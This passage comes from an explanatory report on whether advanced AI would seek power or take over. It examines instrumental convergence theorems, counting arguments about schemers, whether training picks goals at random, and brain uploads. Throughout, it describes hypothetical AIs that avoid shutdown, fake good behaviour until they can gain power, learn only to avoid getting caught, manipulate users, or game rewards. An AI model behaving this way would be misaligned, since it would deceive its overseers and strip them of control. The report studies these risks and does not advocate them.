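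The gap may be narrower for an AI that people are determined to switch off. If it could keep running only by permanently removing everyone's means of stopping it, avoiding shutdown could require a takeover. But the AI might also be able to hide or bargain, or it might be content to let people keep the switch if they promised not to use it. The theorem doesn't compare these options.

Thorstad objects to the shuffling itself because an agent acts on the values it has, and other arrangements of those values don't affect what it does. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime becomes the best choice in 18 of the 24 ways to shuffle these values, but that is hardly evidence that the person was lucky to turn out decent. The shuffles would matter if whatever gave the person those values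 could easily have produced one of the other arrangements. Whether AI training is like that is a separate question.

### Dreamland

Thorstad's remaining objection is a thought experiment in which the same theorem implies that most AIs would be harmless. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which an AI does something harmless inside its own computer, such as counting sheep. The AI can move between any two Dreamland states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland.

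Adding 90 such states to the shutdown state and nine others in the earlier illustration gives 100 states. If all are equally likely to be the AI's favourite, there is a 90% chance that its favourite is in Dreamland. The same reasoning that implied a patient AI would avoid shutdown in nine cases out of ten now implies that it would go to Dreamland in nine cases out of ten.

Thorstad considers two replies. A defender of the theorem could accept that most AIs would enter Dreamland. But developers could then easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching their AIs about it, so it would not be durable.

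In Thorstad's model, nothing outside Dreamland can affect it. This remedy would be less reliable in practice, because Dreamland would need a computer and electricity, and somebody could unplug it. An AI that preferred Dreamland might secure its power supply first, like the agents that wanted to protect their delusion boxes. The remedy also wouldn't work on an AI that wanted paperclips, because it would have no interest in Dreamland.

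The other reply is that a sophisticated AI would recognise that counting a thousand sheep is much the same as counting a thousand and one, and would value the two about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. If 90 states can matter no more than one, the fact that shutdown is a single state is very weak evidence about whether an AI would avoid it.

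The reply can still rescue the original conclusion if there is a reason to merge the Dreamland states and not the nine outside it.

| What counts as a separate state | Shutdown is the favourite | A Dreamland state is the favourite | One of the other states is the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Dreamland | 1 in 10 | – | 9 in 10 |
| Every Dreamland state | 1 in 100 | 90 in 100 | 9 in 100 |
| Dreamland as a whole | 1 in 11 | 1 in 11 | 9 in 11 |

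There may well be such a reason. Many goals that developers might give an AI, such as running a factory or curing a disease, depend on differences in the outside world and not on the number of sheep. For those goals, the last row is the most sensible choice. But choosing it requires an assumption about what AIs will care about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need none.

### Desires drawn at random

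Gallow does assume a probability for each goal. He grants, for the sake of argument, that Sia will have desires and that, unless her developers plan carefully, these will be like a random draw from all possible desires. He represents her desires by assigning a number to each way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy her better.

His random draw meets three conditions. Sia's expected satisfaction is the same in every world. In each world, her satisfaction is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. And knowing how much she likes some worlds gives no information about how much she likes the others.

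Each world also includes the act that brought it about, so Sia can care about how she gets a result. For instance, if she mainly wants to calculate pi, she might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to take over the world.

In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would give her a galaxy and the other would leave her in a cupboard. The difference between the acts' expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent numbers, each as likely to fall above its average as below it by the same amount. The averages cancel, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative.

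Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. The chance of takeover also depends on what share of Sia's options are ways to take over. If she had ten options with equally uncertain results, nine of them ways to take over and one a way to cooperate, her favourite would be a takeover nine times in ten. If only one were a takeover and the rest were ways to cooperate, that would fall to one time in ten. We can't learn which situation she will be in by drawing her desires at random.

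#### Three small biases

With three or more acts to choose from, Sia favours those that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average over them, so likes and dislikes partly cancel out. An act with a certain result has the full value of one world, so it is more often the best option and also more often the worst.

Gallow proves this for desires that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to √(Σ P²), where the sum covers the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. This is 1 for a guaranteed result and √(4 × 1/16), or 0.5, for four equally likely results. If one act had a guaranteed result and two others each had four equally likely ones, Sia would choose the first act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. In Gallow's own illustration, the chances are 38%,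 33% and 29%. Without assuming a bell curve, he shows that each of n acts has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

It isn't clear that taking over leaves less to chance than cooperating. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to create one could depend on how people fought back. New technology and greater intelligence might also make Sia's future less predictable.

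The other biases Gallow describes appear when Sia makes a series of choices. In many simple cases, she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can choose later between outcomes a and b, and if she changes them, she will take a. There are then three possible results: she keeps her desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three.

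There are exceptions. Gallow imagines two buttons. Pressing the left one makes Sia want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one makes her want only to press the left. If she now wants to press the left button as often as possible, changing her desires helps her do it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further and argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

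Sia is also more likely to choose options that leave her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose from nine others. If the ten prizes are equally likely to be her favourite, she waits nine times out of ten, as often as the patient AI avoided shutdown.

But this is different from wanting to survive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. She is much more likely to play than to take the safe option at once, because many plans begin with playing, such as stopping after one round or stopping after two. Like Dreamland, this example counts each plan as a separate thing that Sia might want, but an agent with ordinary goals might see each later round as another risk of death.

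Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. Even where a bias makes an action more likely, the action may still be unlikely. Someone asked to choose a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

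His result is strong evidence against the idea that rationality alone leads to takeover. It is weaker evidence about AIs with recognisable goals, because he assumes that we can't infer how much Sia likes one world from how much she likes another. A randomly drawn Sia could love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have much more regular preferences, and that regularity is why steel and electricity would be useful to it.

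#### An argument without a random draw

*The Veto Variable* replies to Gallow with an argument that doesn't depend on drawing an AI's goal at random from the possible goals. It argues that for any AI that must keep running to achieve its goal, people's power to switch it off or change the goal is a disadvantage, however common similar goals are. The argument covers AIs that regard their goal as settled and see no value in correction by people, and it excludes goals that depend on the welfare of the people who hold this power.

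The conclusion is hard to avoid for an AI of this kind, but it establishes only the direction of the incentive. *The Veto Variable* concedes that predicting what the AI will do also requires knowing the incentive's size. Human control might set back the AI's goals far less than removing that control would. The argument also doesn't show how common such AIs would be.

### Four kinds of power

Tarsney assumes less about the random draw than Gallow does. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, and its goals satisfy three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a goal is. Every region of possible utilities has some chance of containing the agent's own. And the agent almost certainly doesn't value every outcome equally. Tarsney does not assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

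In his model, an agent can also reach the same final outcome by different routes, and cares only about the outcome. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. He defines "wider" in four ways and proves a proposition about each.

| Kind of power | What the stronger position offers | What a random agent does |
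|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | is more likely than not to choose it |
| Interiority | every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to adjust each in any direction | almost certainly chooses it |
| Permuted inclusion | as for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | is at least as likely as not to choose it |
| Permuted interiority | as for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | is more likely than not to choose it |

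Suppose the outcomes are coffee, tea and juice. A café that serves coffee and tea is stronger by inclusion than one that serves only coffee. The extra drink can't make anyone worse off, and people who prefer tea to coffee will choose the larger menu. People who like coffee best don't mind which café they visit, so the stronger café is more likely to attract a random customer but isn't certain to.

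To illustrate interiority, imagine a machine that serves each of three drinks with a probability of one in three. A better machine lets you raise the probability of any one drink to 40% and lower the other two to 30%. Anyone with any preference among the drinks would choose the better machine. More money or computing power might help an agent in a similar way, although Tarsney admits that it takes considerable idealisation to say that they help with every goal.

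Relabelling lets one compare positions that offer different things. A café with coffee and tea is stronger by permuted inclusion than one with only juice, because if "juice" is relabelled "coffee", the larger menu includes everything on the smaller one. A random agent is at least as likely to choose the stronger position, but not always more likely. In Tarsney's counterexample, one path gives coffee, tea and juice with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between two sets of probabilities, either 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second path offers more choice, but anyone who prefers coffee to tea takes the first, and anyone who prefers tea to coffee takes the second. Since the two preferences are equally likely, so are the two paths. Under permuted interiority, a random agent is more likely to choose the stronger position, because it leaves some room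 for adjustment in every direction, though an agent may still prefer what only the weaker position offers.

Survival fits the definition of inclusion fairly well, because a dead agent has no choices left and a living one could usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Gallow objects that definitions of this sort make the value of power trivial. If an agent gives up nothing to gain an ability, having it is never a disadvantage, but the same is true of unimportant things such as birthday candles.

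Tarsney answers that, by his results, any agent that cares about something would also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position stronger by interiority. He agrees, though, that these comparisons rarely apply exactly, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

#### Why power has no complete ranking

Tarsney's fifth proposition rules out a single scale that could measure the power of any position and predict which of two positions a random agent would choose.

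Suppose an agent must choose between two powers over three possible outcomes. A veto eliminates one outcome of its choice and leaves the other two with a 50% chance each. A boost raises one outcome of its choice to a 60% chance and leaves the other two with 20% each. An easily pleased agent values the outcomes at 0, 1 and 1, and a hard-to-please agent values them at 1, 0 and 0.

| Agent | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost | Choice |
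|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | veto |
| Hard to please (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 | boost |

The easily pleased agent only needs to avoid the one bad outcome, so the veto gives it everything it wants. The hard-to-please agent needs the one good outcome, and the boost makes that more likely. Treating the outcomes alike doesn't determine how many agents are of each type. A random agent will probably choose the veto if nearly all agents are easily pleased, and the boost if nearly all are hard to please.

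Most agents would fall between the two. If the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m, the veto is worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost 0.6 + 0.2m, so the agent chooses the veto when m is above one-third. If each outcome's utility were an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, two-thirds of agents would choose the veto. A different distribution could give almost any fraction.

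The same uncertainty affects predictions about takeover. An agent's choice depends on c, the value it gets from cooperating. A rule that treats all outcomes alike does not determine whether c is usually close to 0 or 1.

### When power is nearly absolute

Tarsney finds that this uncertainty matters much less for an agent that could gain absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option could be better than absolute power for an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent could then choose its favourite outcome. Nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive.

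The earlier rule, that an AI attempts a takeover when its chance of success p is greater than c, can illustrate this with three large hypothetical groups of AIs. In the hard-to-please group, each AI's c is the lowest of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, so the fraction that would attempt a takeover is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. In the mixed group, c is a single random number, and the fraction is p. In the easily pleased group, c is the highest of ten, and the fraction is p¹⁰.

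| Chance of success | Hard to please | Mixed | Easily pleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost all | 90% | 35% |
| 99% | almost all | 99% | 90% |

If a takeover has even odds of succeeding, the fraction of AIs that would attempt one could be almost anything, depending on the group. If the chance of success is 99%, the fraction is at least nine in ten in all three groups. So knowing how to count goals matters less as an AI's lead grows.

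Tarsney makes exceptions for agents that already expect to do very well without more power and for agents that would have to give up a lot to get it. Both exceptions could apply to many AIs at once. For example, credible promises of resources might raise c above 0.99 for every AI in the easily pleased group.

An AI's final goals might also include an aversion to seeking power. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we should think it no more likely to dislike seeking power for its own sake than to like it. On that assumption, these preferences would not clearly reverse the general tendency to seek power. But an AI's developers do know something about it, and they might train it to dislike taking control.

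An AI with many powerful rivals will usually be unable to gain absolute power, and seeking power may be risky and mean giving up other things it wants. Tarsney thinks we may then be able to predict relatively little about what AIs will do from instrumental convergence.

One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers but would go along with any other topping that someone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without having disempowered the others. People would not go along with an AI that wanted to turn their cities into paperclip factories. When agents want different things and none will give way, one can be sure of getting what it wants only if the others can't stop it. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense leads an agent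 to disempower others.

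## Does training pick an AI's goals at random?

Before deploying an AI, engineers adjust it until it behaves well in training, so its goals aren't drawn at random from all possible goals. Someone could therefore believe that most possible goals favour takeover and still expect most real AIs to be harmless. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, came close to this view in a conversation on 27 October 2013, when he was a biophysicist at Stanford. He agreed that "in some mathematical sense" most possible AIs are paperclip maximisers, but he found Yudkowsky's account of how a real AI would go wrong implausible.

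Three other people took part. Luke Muehlhauser worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Holden Karnofsky co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript.

### The smiling faces

Yudkowsky described an AI whose programmers watch it make people happy 10,000 times and wrongly conclude that happiness is its goal. Its actual goal is to produce smiles, and at first it can get them only by pleasing people. Once it can make smiling faces directly, it covers the world with them and stops making anyone happy, though its goal hasn't changed.

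Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI". Amodei pointed out that the AI would need a detailed model of human happiness to get its first smiles, and he thought it strange that such a sophisticated system would have such a crude goal. Yudkowsky replied that the AI had understood the difference between smiles and happiness all along, and that it was the programmers who had misunderstood.

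He saw some value in testing. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and an AI then passes n independent tests, the chance that it fails the next one is 1/(n + 2), or about one in 10,000 after 10,000 successes. But this holds only if the next case comes from the same range of situations as the tests, so it does not cover the day when the AI can first make smiles without people.

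Steinhardt answered that the world changes all the time, even before an AI becomes superintelligent, and that an AI unable to cope with change wouldn't last long. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would first fail because they misunderstood the world, so safety and competence might go together to some extent. Yudkowsky thought that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but that one could work and still be dangerous.

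### Why a wrong value might survive

Yudkowsky's main argument was that experience corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its unwanted values. An AI that believes things fall upwards will soon make a bad prediction, and will then either correct the belief or be useless. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is "reality bites back". An AI that wants paperclips gets no such correction, because its predictions can all be accurate and its plans can all succeed. If an accident changed a tenth of its values, the rest would give it no evidence that the change was a mistake.

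Steinhardt thought an AI would learn what people really want in order to predict them. People may agree to something because they have thought it over, because an emotional appeal moved them, or because somebody interfered with their brains. An AI that treated these cases alike would predict people badly. Yudkowsky was doubtful because a paperclip maximiser trying to manipulate people would need to know that they feel losses more keenly than gains, but would have no reason to work out what they would want without this quirk.

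Still, both men accepted that an AI could understand human values without being motivated by them. Steinhardt conceded that people's actual desires might be one of a thousand concepts in the AI's model of people, with nothing connecting that concept to the AI's actions.

Yudkowsky disagreed with Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Amodei about how much an AI would learn about human concepts without being taught. MIRI's summary of the conversation uses the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. Steinhardt, Karnofsky and Amodei thought that "is she a person?" picks out a natural category, which an AI would form anyway while learning about the world. Yudkowsky thought it didn't. If the other three were right, developers would mainly have to connect the AI's choices to a concept it already had. Otherwise, they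 would have to teach it the concept as well.

Takeover came up when the group discussed an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Amodei and Steinhardt thought an oracle was fairly plausible and that people could examine its internal workings without too much difficulty. Yudkowsky guessed that an oracle with no goals would take fifty years longer to develop than a safe AI with goals. An oracle with goals might manipulate its users. For example, if people asked it for a device to help cure malaria, it might include a small new AI in the design, labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei thought developers would notice, because they could ask the oracle what would happen with and without that component.

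In the transcript, Amodei suggested that an AI's values might stay close to human ones if its design never moved far from "the human cluster". Yudkowsky was very sceptical of this. Amodei's suggestion was the closest anyone came to mentioning uploads.

### Different goals, same behaviour

The smiling-faces example relies on the fact that two goals can produce the same behaviour for a long time. Let A be the goal of making people happy and B the goal of producing smiles. By the ordinary rules of probability,

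P(A | data)/P(B | data) = P(A)/P(B) × P(data | A)/P(data | B)

The left side compares how likely the two goals are after we have watched the AI. The first fraction on the right compares how likely they were beforehand, and the second compares how likely each goal made the behaviour we saw. If both goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the second fraction is 1, and even 10,000 successes leave the odds unchanged. The odds then depend only on how likely the training method was to produce each goal.

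Similarly, parents who punish a child for stealing may teach him not to steal, or only not to get caught. In a conversation with Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, the blogger who criticised xAI's plan, asked why AIs shouldn't learn the first lesson, as most children do. He imagined a five-year-old who is so bad at judging when he will get caught that "never steal" serves him better than any cleverer rule. The child settles on that rule and never revises it.

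Yudkowsky replied that children are born with the materials for a conscience. An animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather has inherited a mechanism for doing so, and a species without it might freeze. Similarly, punishment works on children partly because of instincts that evolved among people who traded favours and tried to cheat each other. He estimated that the inherited instructions for wiring a human brain take up only about 7.5 megabytes. He reached this figure by supposing that 90% of the genome's roughly 750 megabytes does nothing and that a tenth of the rest concerns the brain. Engineers train an AI by a very different process called gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a huge set of numbers to reduce the system's errors.

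This is a good reason not to assume that an AI will learn what a child would, but it doesn't show that the AI will learn the worse lesson. Alexander's example of the five-year-old suggests a remedy, which is to catch an AI misbehaving when it thinks nobody is watching. But an AI that had learned only to avoid getting caught could respond by getting better at recognising tests.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a different example of the gap between what a process selects for and what it produces. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, but it did so by giving them a desire for sex. Once people had birth control, they could satisfy that desire without having children. An AI rewarded for winning at chess might likewise come to value boards with more white pieces than black ones, and fill the world with such boards if it had the power.

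Yudkowsky and Soares also draw an analogy with evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A critical review called *unfalsifiable stories of doom* summarises the book's central claim as being that training methods like today's will produce AIs with preferences very different from ours, and that once those AIs are more powerful than us, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The review objects that the book offers no theory that data could refute. That objection is fair for predictions about what an AI would do once it was sure to win, because nobody can safely test them. But researchers can test whether training produces unintended goals, and they have done so with small systems.

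### Experiments that told the goals apart

In a 2022 experiment that Thorstad cites, Langosco and colleagues trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. When they put it in places with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. They trained another agent to fetch a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Moving the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem.

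The formula explains why so few levels made such a difference. Suppose there were 1,000 training levels, and the coin was away from its usual place in 20 of them. An agent that only ran to the right would do as well as a coin-fetching agent in 980 levels but usually fail in the other 20, so training would favour fetching the coin. But the engineers have to realise that the coin's position matters. Nobody can vary everything that might matter, and a real opportunity to take over the world is especially hard to include in training.

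The unintended goals in these experiments were all closely related to the intended ones. The agents came to pursue keys or the right-hand edge, both of which had helped them earn rewards. This is evidence against the idea that training picks goals at random. It is much weaker evidence against takeover, because an AI that ran a company could come to pursue money or computing power in the same way that the agent came to pursue keys.

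The 2026 experiments on risk aversion, described earlier, suggest something similar about language models. After training on small stakes, Zhang and colleagues' model became much more cautious about enormous ones, though not consistently. A random change would be unlikely to produce so large a shift in the intended direction. Dhoot and colleagues' models came to prefer immediate rewards, which nobody had meant to teach them. So training can generalise broadly and still leave gaps or have side effects, though neither experiment shows which final goals, if any, the models acquired.

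### What does counting prove about training?

Carlsmith has argued that training might produce "schemers", AIs that behave well only to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals would give it a reason to fake good behaviour. An AI that behaved well sincerely would need a much more specific goal. In a sense, then, more possible schemers than possible sincere AIs would do well in training.

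Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. Caballero and colleagues trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million addition problems that use two numbers of up to four digits, and it learned to add. The possible sums run from 0 to 19,998. If training had picked at random from all the functions that fit those 992 problems, the network would have had a one in 19,999 chance of getting any other problem right, and would have solved only about 5,000 of the rest.

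The bad solutions do exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues searched for networks that had learned their training examples almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new ones. They found many, often quite close to a network that ordinary training by gradient descent had produced. That training had reached none of the bad networks, and the one it produced got 98.5% of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope are right that a large number of bad possibilities doesn't make a bad result likely. But their parody is about overfitting, which engineers can measure and have spent decades learning to avoid. Engineers set aside some examples, test the network on them and change their methods if it does badly. This procedure won't find a schemer that passes every test while it is weak.

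Belrose and Pope also offer positive reasons to expect few schemers. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. This is some evidence against schemers, but adding the word "not" to a request can reverse what a language model does, so networks can learn abrupt changes when those changes are useful.

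An online essay called *counting arguments in ai safety* takes a position between the two sides, using a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. In the puzzle, a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random. Each method is a fair reading of "random", just as there were several fair ways to count goals.

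One reader objected that, under almost any description of the possible goals, only a tiny fraction would be friendly. The essay's writer replied that of all the sets of DNA that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, yet natural selection produces legs again and again. He thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how training works. That seems about right, because counting can show that friendly goals won't appear by luck, but not how strongly developers' training favours them.

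### Does a trained AI have a goal at all?

Belrose and Pope think that when people say an AI has a goal, they are usually just summarising a pattern in its behaviour. An AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may or may not find it helpful to call the result a goal. Talk of picking a goal suggests instead that the goal is separate from the rest of the AI's mind.

They argue that even an AI with an explicit objective inside it might not pursue that objective in the world. In their example, a hospital system asks a language model for treatment plans, then chooses the one that another program rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the system asked for vastly more plans, they expect it would choose an absurd one, such as telling the staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to start blackmailing administrators.

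But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need a goal slot either. He told Alexander that a blender has no goal of blending apples, however well it blends them. His test is how it behaves, and he would change his mind if the blender pushed itself off the counter, broke into the fridge, fetched some apples and blended them, and did so in several different houses. An AI that reliably found new routes to power would be dangerous whether it had an inner objective or a very large collection of habits.

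Grace doubts that the market will demand AIs like that. An AI might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, who forecasts sales and makes plans but doesn't invent tiny machines to control customers' brains. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If the most single-minded AIs caused trouble for their owners, the owners would have a reason to buy less ambitious ones.

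She admits that owners would probably still choose AIs that are more ambitious than is good for everyone, because other people would suffer some of the harm. An AI might also make itself more single-minded. In 2013, Yudkowsky said a paperclip maximiser could start out as "a big soup of heuristics" and later turn itself into a more consistent agent, but Steinhardt and Amodei disagreed.

Grace also thinks this could fail. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to make these preferences consistent by lowering its opinion of oranges to match its opinion of pears, it will prefer bananas to pears, pears to apples, and apples to bananas, which is still circular. An AI that kept trying might eventually reach consistent preferences, but this isn't guaranteed.

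### How wrong would its values have to be?

People's values differ, and most of us could live in a future shaped by somebody else's. Grace concludes that an AI's values only have to be close enough to ours, and she thinks training might get them very close.

Yudkowsky holds that human value is "fragile", meaning that a future missing one important part of it could be worth almost nothing. Muehlhauser's 2013 example was a future with everything right except that nobody in it is conscious. Grace replies that a face without a nose doesn't look much like a face either, yet networks trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might forget an important one, but she expects an AI that learned from many examples to make smaller errors.

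She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the values its developers want. Its real values could be almost anything, so good results in training would be little evidence of how close those values were to ours.

A small average error can also become serious when an AI searches hard for the best option. Suppose an AI has learned to rate plans almost as people would, but one in every million plans it considers is a terrible one that it wrongly gives the highest possible rating. If it considered ten plans, it would have about a one in 100,000 chance of finding such a plan. If it considered ten million, the chance would be above 99.99%, and it would probably choose one of the terrible plans. The hospital system that never operates goes wrong in much the same way. This gives developers a reason to limit how widely an AI searches, as a quantilizer does. It also means that how accurate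 an AI's values are in everyday cases is only a rough guide to what it would do with far more options.

Thorstad accepts that training will sometimes produce the wrong goals, but he asks why anyone should expect them to be so wrong that the AI would accept permanently disempowering humanity. In one standard example, researchers rewarded an agent for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. That error is far from catastrophic, and Thorstad adds that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. He expects such errors to become rarer and less serious as AIs become more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

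He also draws on the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who argued in 2023 that language agents are less dangerous than older designs. A language agent plans with a language model and can store its goals and plans in ordinary language. Its developers don't have to turn "cure cancer" into a formula that the AI will follow literally, because the model can already interpret the phrase as people mean it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours to test cures faster. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

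GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that a language model forms the concepts people use to talk about right and wrong, much as Steinhardt expected in the 2013 conversation. Its developers can build on those concepts. The answer also makes Russell's scenario less likely to happen through a simple misunderstanding.

Such an answer is weak evidence about what would motivate a far more capable AI. The AI that wanted smiles could also have explained why people prefer happiness, and an AI that had learned only not to get caught would give the same answer as one that objected to giving people tumours. Thorstad could fairly reply that refusing is also behaviour, and that models which consistently act on their moral understanding give us some reason to expect that to continue. How strong that reason is depends on whether they still act on that understanding when it conflicts with another goal they have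 learned, and when they don't think anyone is testing them.

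## Would an uploaded human mind behave differently?

Developers who train an AI choose what to reward, then have to work out what goals it has learned. An upload copied from a person's brain would instead start with the motives of someone whom family and colleagues had known for decades. Those motives might keep it from taking over, unless the copying went wrong or living as software changed them.

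### Making an upload

To upload a mind, engineers would need to record what a brain does, map its structure and build a model that fits both. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. While the brain is alive, electrodes or fluorescent indicators record how its neurons respond. After death, technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The map shows which neurons connect, and the recordings help to set how each one behaves in the model. The model then runs on a computer, connected to a simulated or robotic body that provides sensory input and carries out actions.

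Nobody is close to uploading a human mind. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and for the adult fruit fly, but they have not yet recorded the firing of individual neurons across any animal's whole brain. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an online memo written with an AI's help, the most advanced model of a whole animal as of 2026 reproduces a worm's basic movements but can't learn and doesn't copy any individual worm. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that models of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

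### The case for a difference

A faithful copy of the retired schoolteacher from the start of the report would love the people she loves and resent unfairness as she does. She gets bored doing one thing all day, and she values her first comfortable house far more than she would a second. The paperclip AI has none of these traits. In the earlier inequality, p − k > c, the schoolteacher has a high c (the value of cooperating) because a modest share of resources satisfies most of her desires, and a high k (how bad the attempt itself would be for her) because she hates hurting people.

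Much of the dispute about how to count possible goals also doesn't apply to uploads. About eight billion people already show what human motives are like, so nobody has to imagine drawing the schoolteacher's goals at random or guess which goals a training method favours. Human motives vary widely, but they cover only a small part of the range of possible goals.

Her good record would also count for more than an AI's. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which matches what a system does, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if you ask about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either remember or say that it didn't.

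If emulation works, the copy is kind for the same reasons the schoolteacher is, whatever they are. Unlike the AI that wanted smiles, it should therefore stay kind in any situation where she would. But nothing in her life so far is evidence of how she would act if nobody could stop her.

Some human desires also have no obvious limit. A person who wants to be richer than her neighbours will want more whenever they get more. Someone who gives 1% of her income to famine relief may be very gentle, but relieving suffering could take every resource within her reach, so she might take over the world to end malaria. An upload could also live for as long as its computer kept running, so an ordinary desire for safety might lead it to plan thousands of years ahead.

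### An imperfect copy

Some parts of a brain are much easier to copy than others. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* distinguishes how neurons pass signals, over milliseconds, from how they change as the brain learns, over hours and days. Scientists understand signalling fairly well, and it seems robust, since patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. They understand the learning rules much less well, and small chemical changes disturb them. For example, common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and lack of sleep badly impairs memory.

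The memo concludes that a copy with slightly wrong learning rules would probably still speak coherently, but would drift from the original as if it had been taking a drug for years. Its writer thinks an upload could easily turn out "effectively drunk or insane". Engineers couldn't go back for a detail they had missed, because the scan destroys the brain. They would also have to guess a lot. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models still mostly leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond, and that nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

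Many such errors would leave the copy confused, and a confused copy is unlikely to take over the world. The dangerous errors weaken affection or guilt but leave planning intact. People with little empathy can still plan well, so a brain can work that way. A copy like this would have a much smaller k than the schoolteacher, but might sound just like her in an interview. Even a week of questioning by her friends could miss a fault that takes a year to develop.

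Emulation research might also produce something dangerous long before it produced a whole person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers can't reach a whole emulation without first making partial ones, which other developers could use to build more capable AIs. A copy of the brain's learning methods, without the parts that make people care about each other, would have none of the advantages of starting with a human.

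### Changes the upload makes to itself

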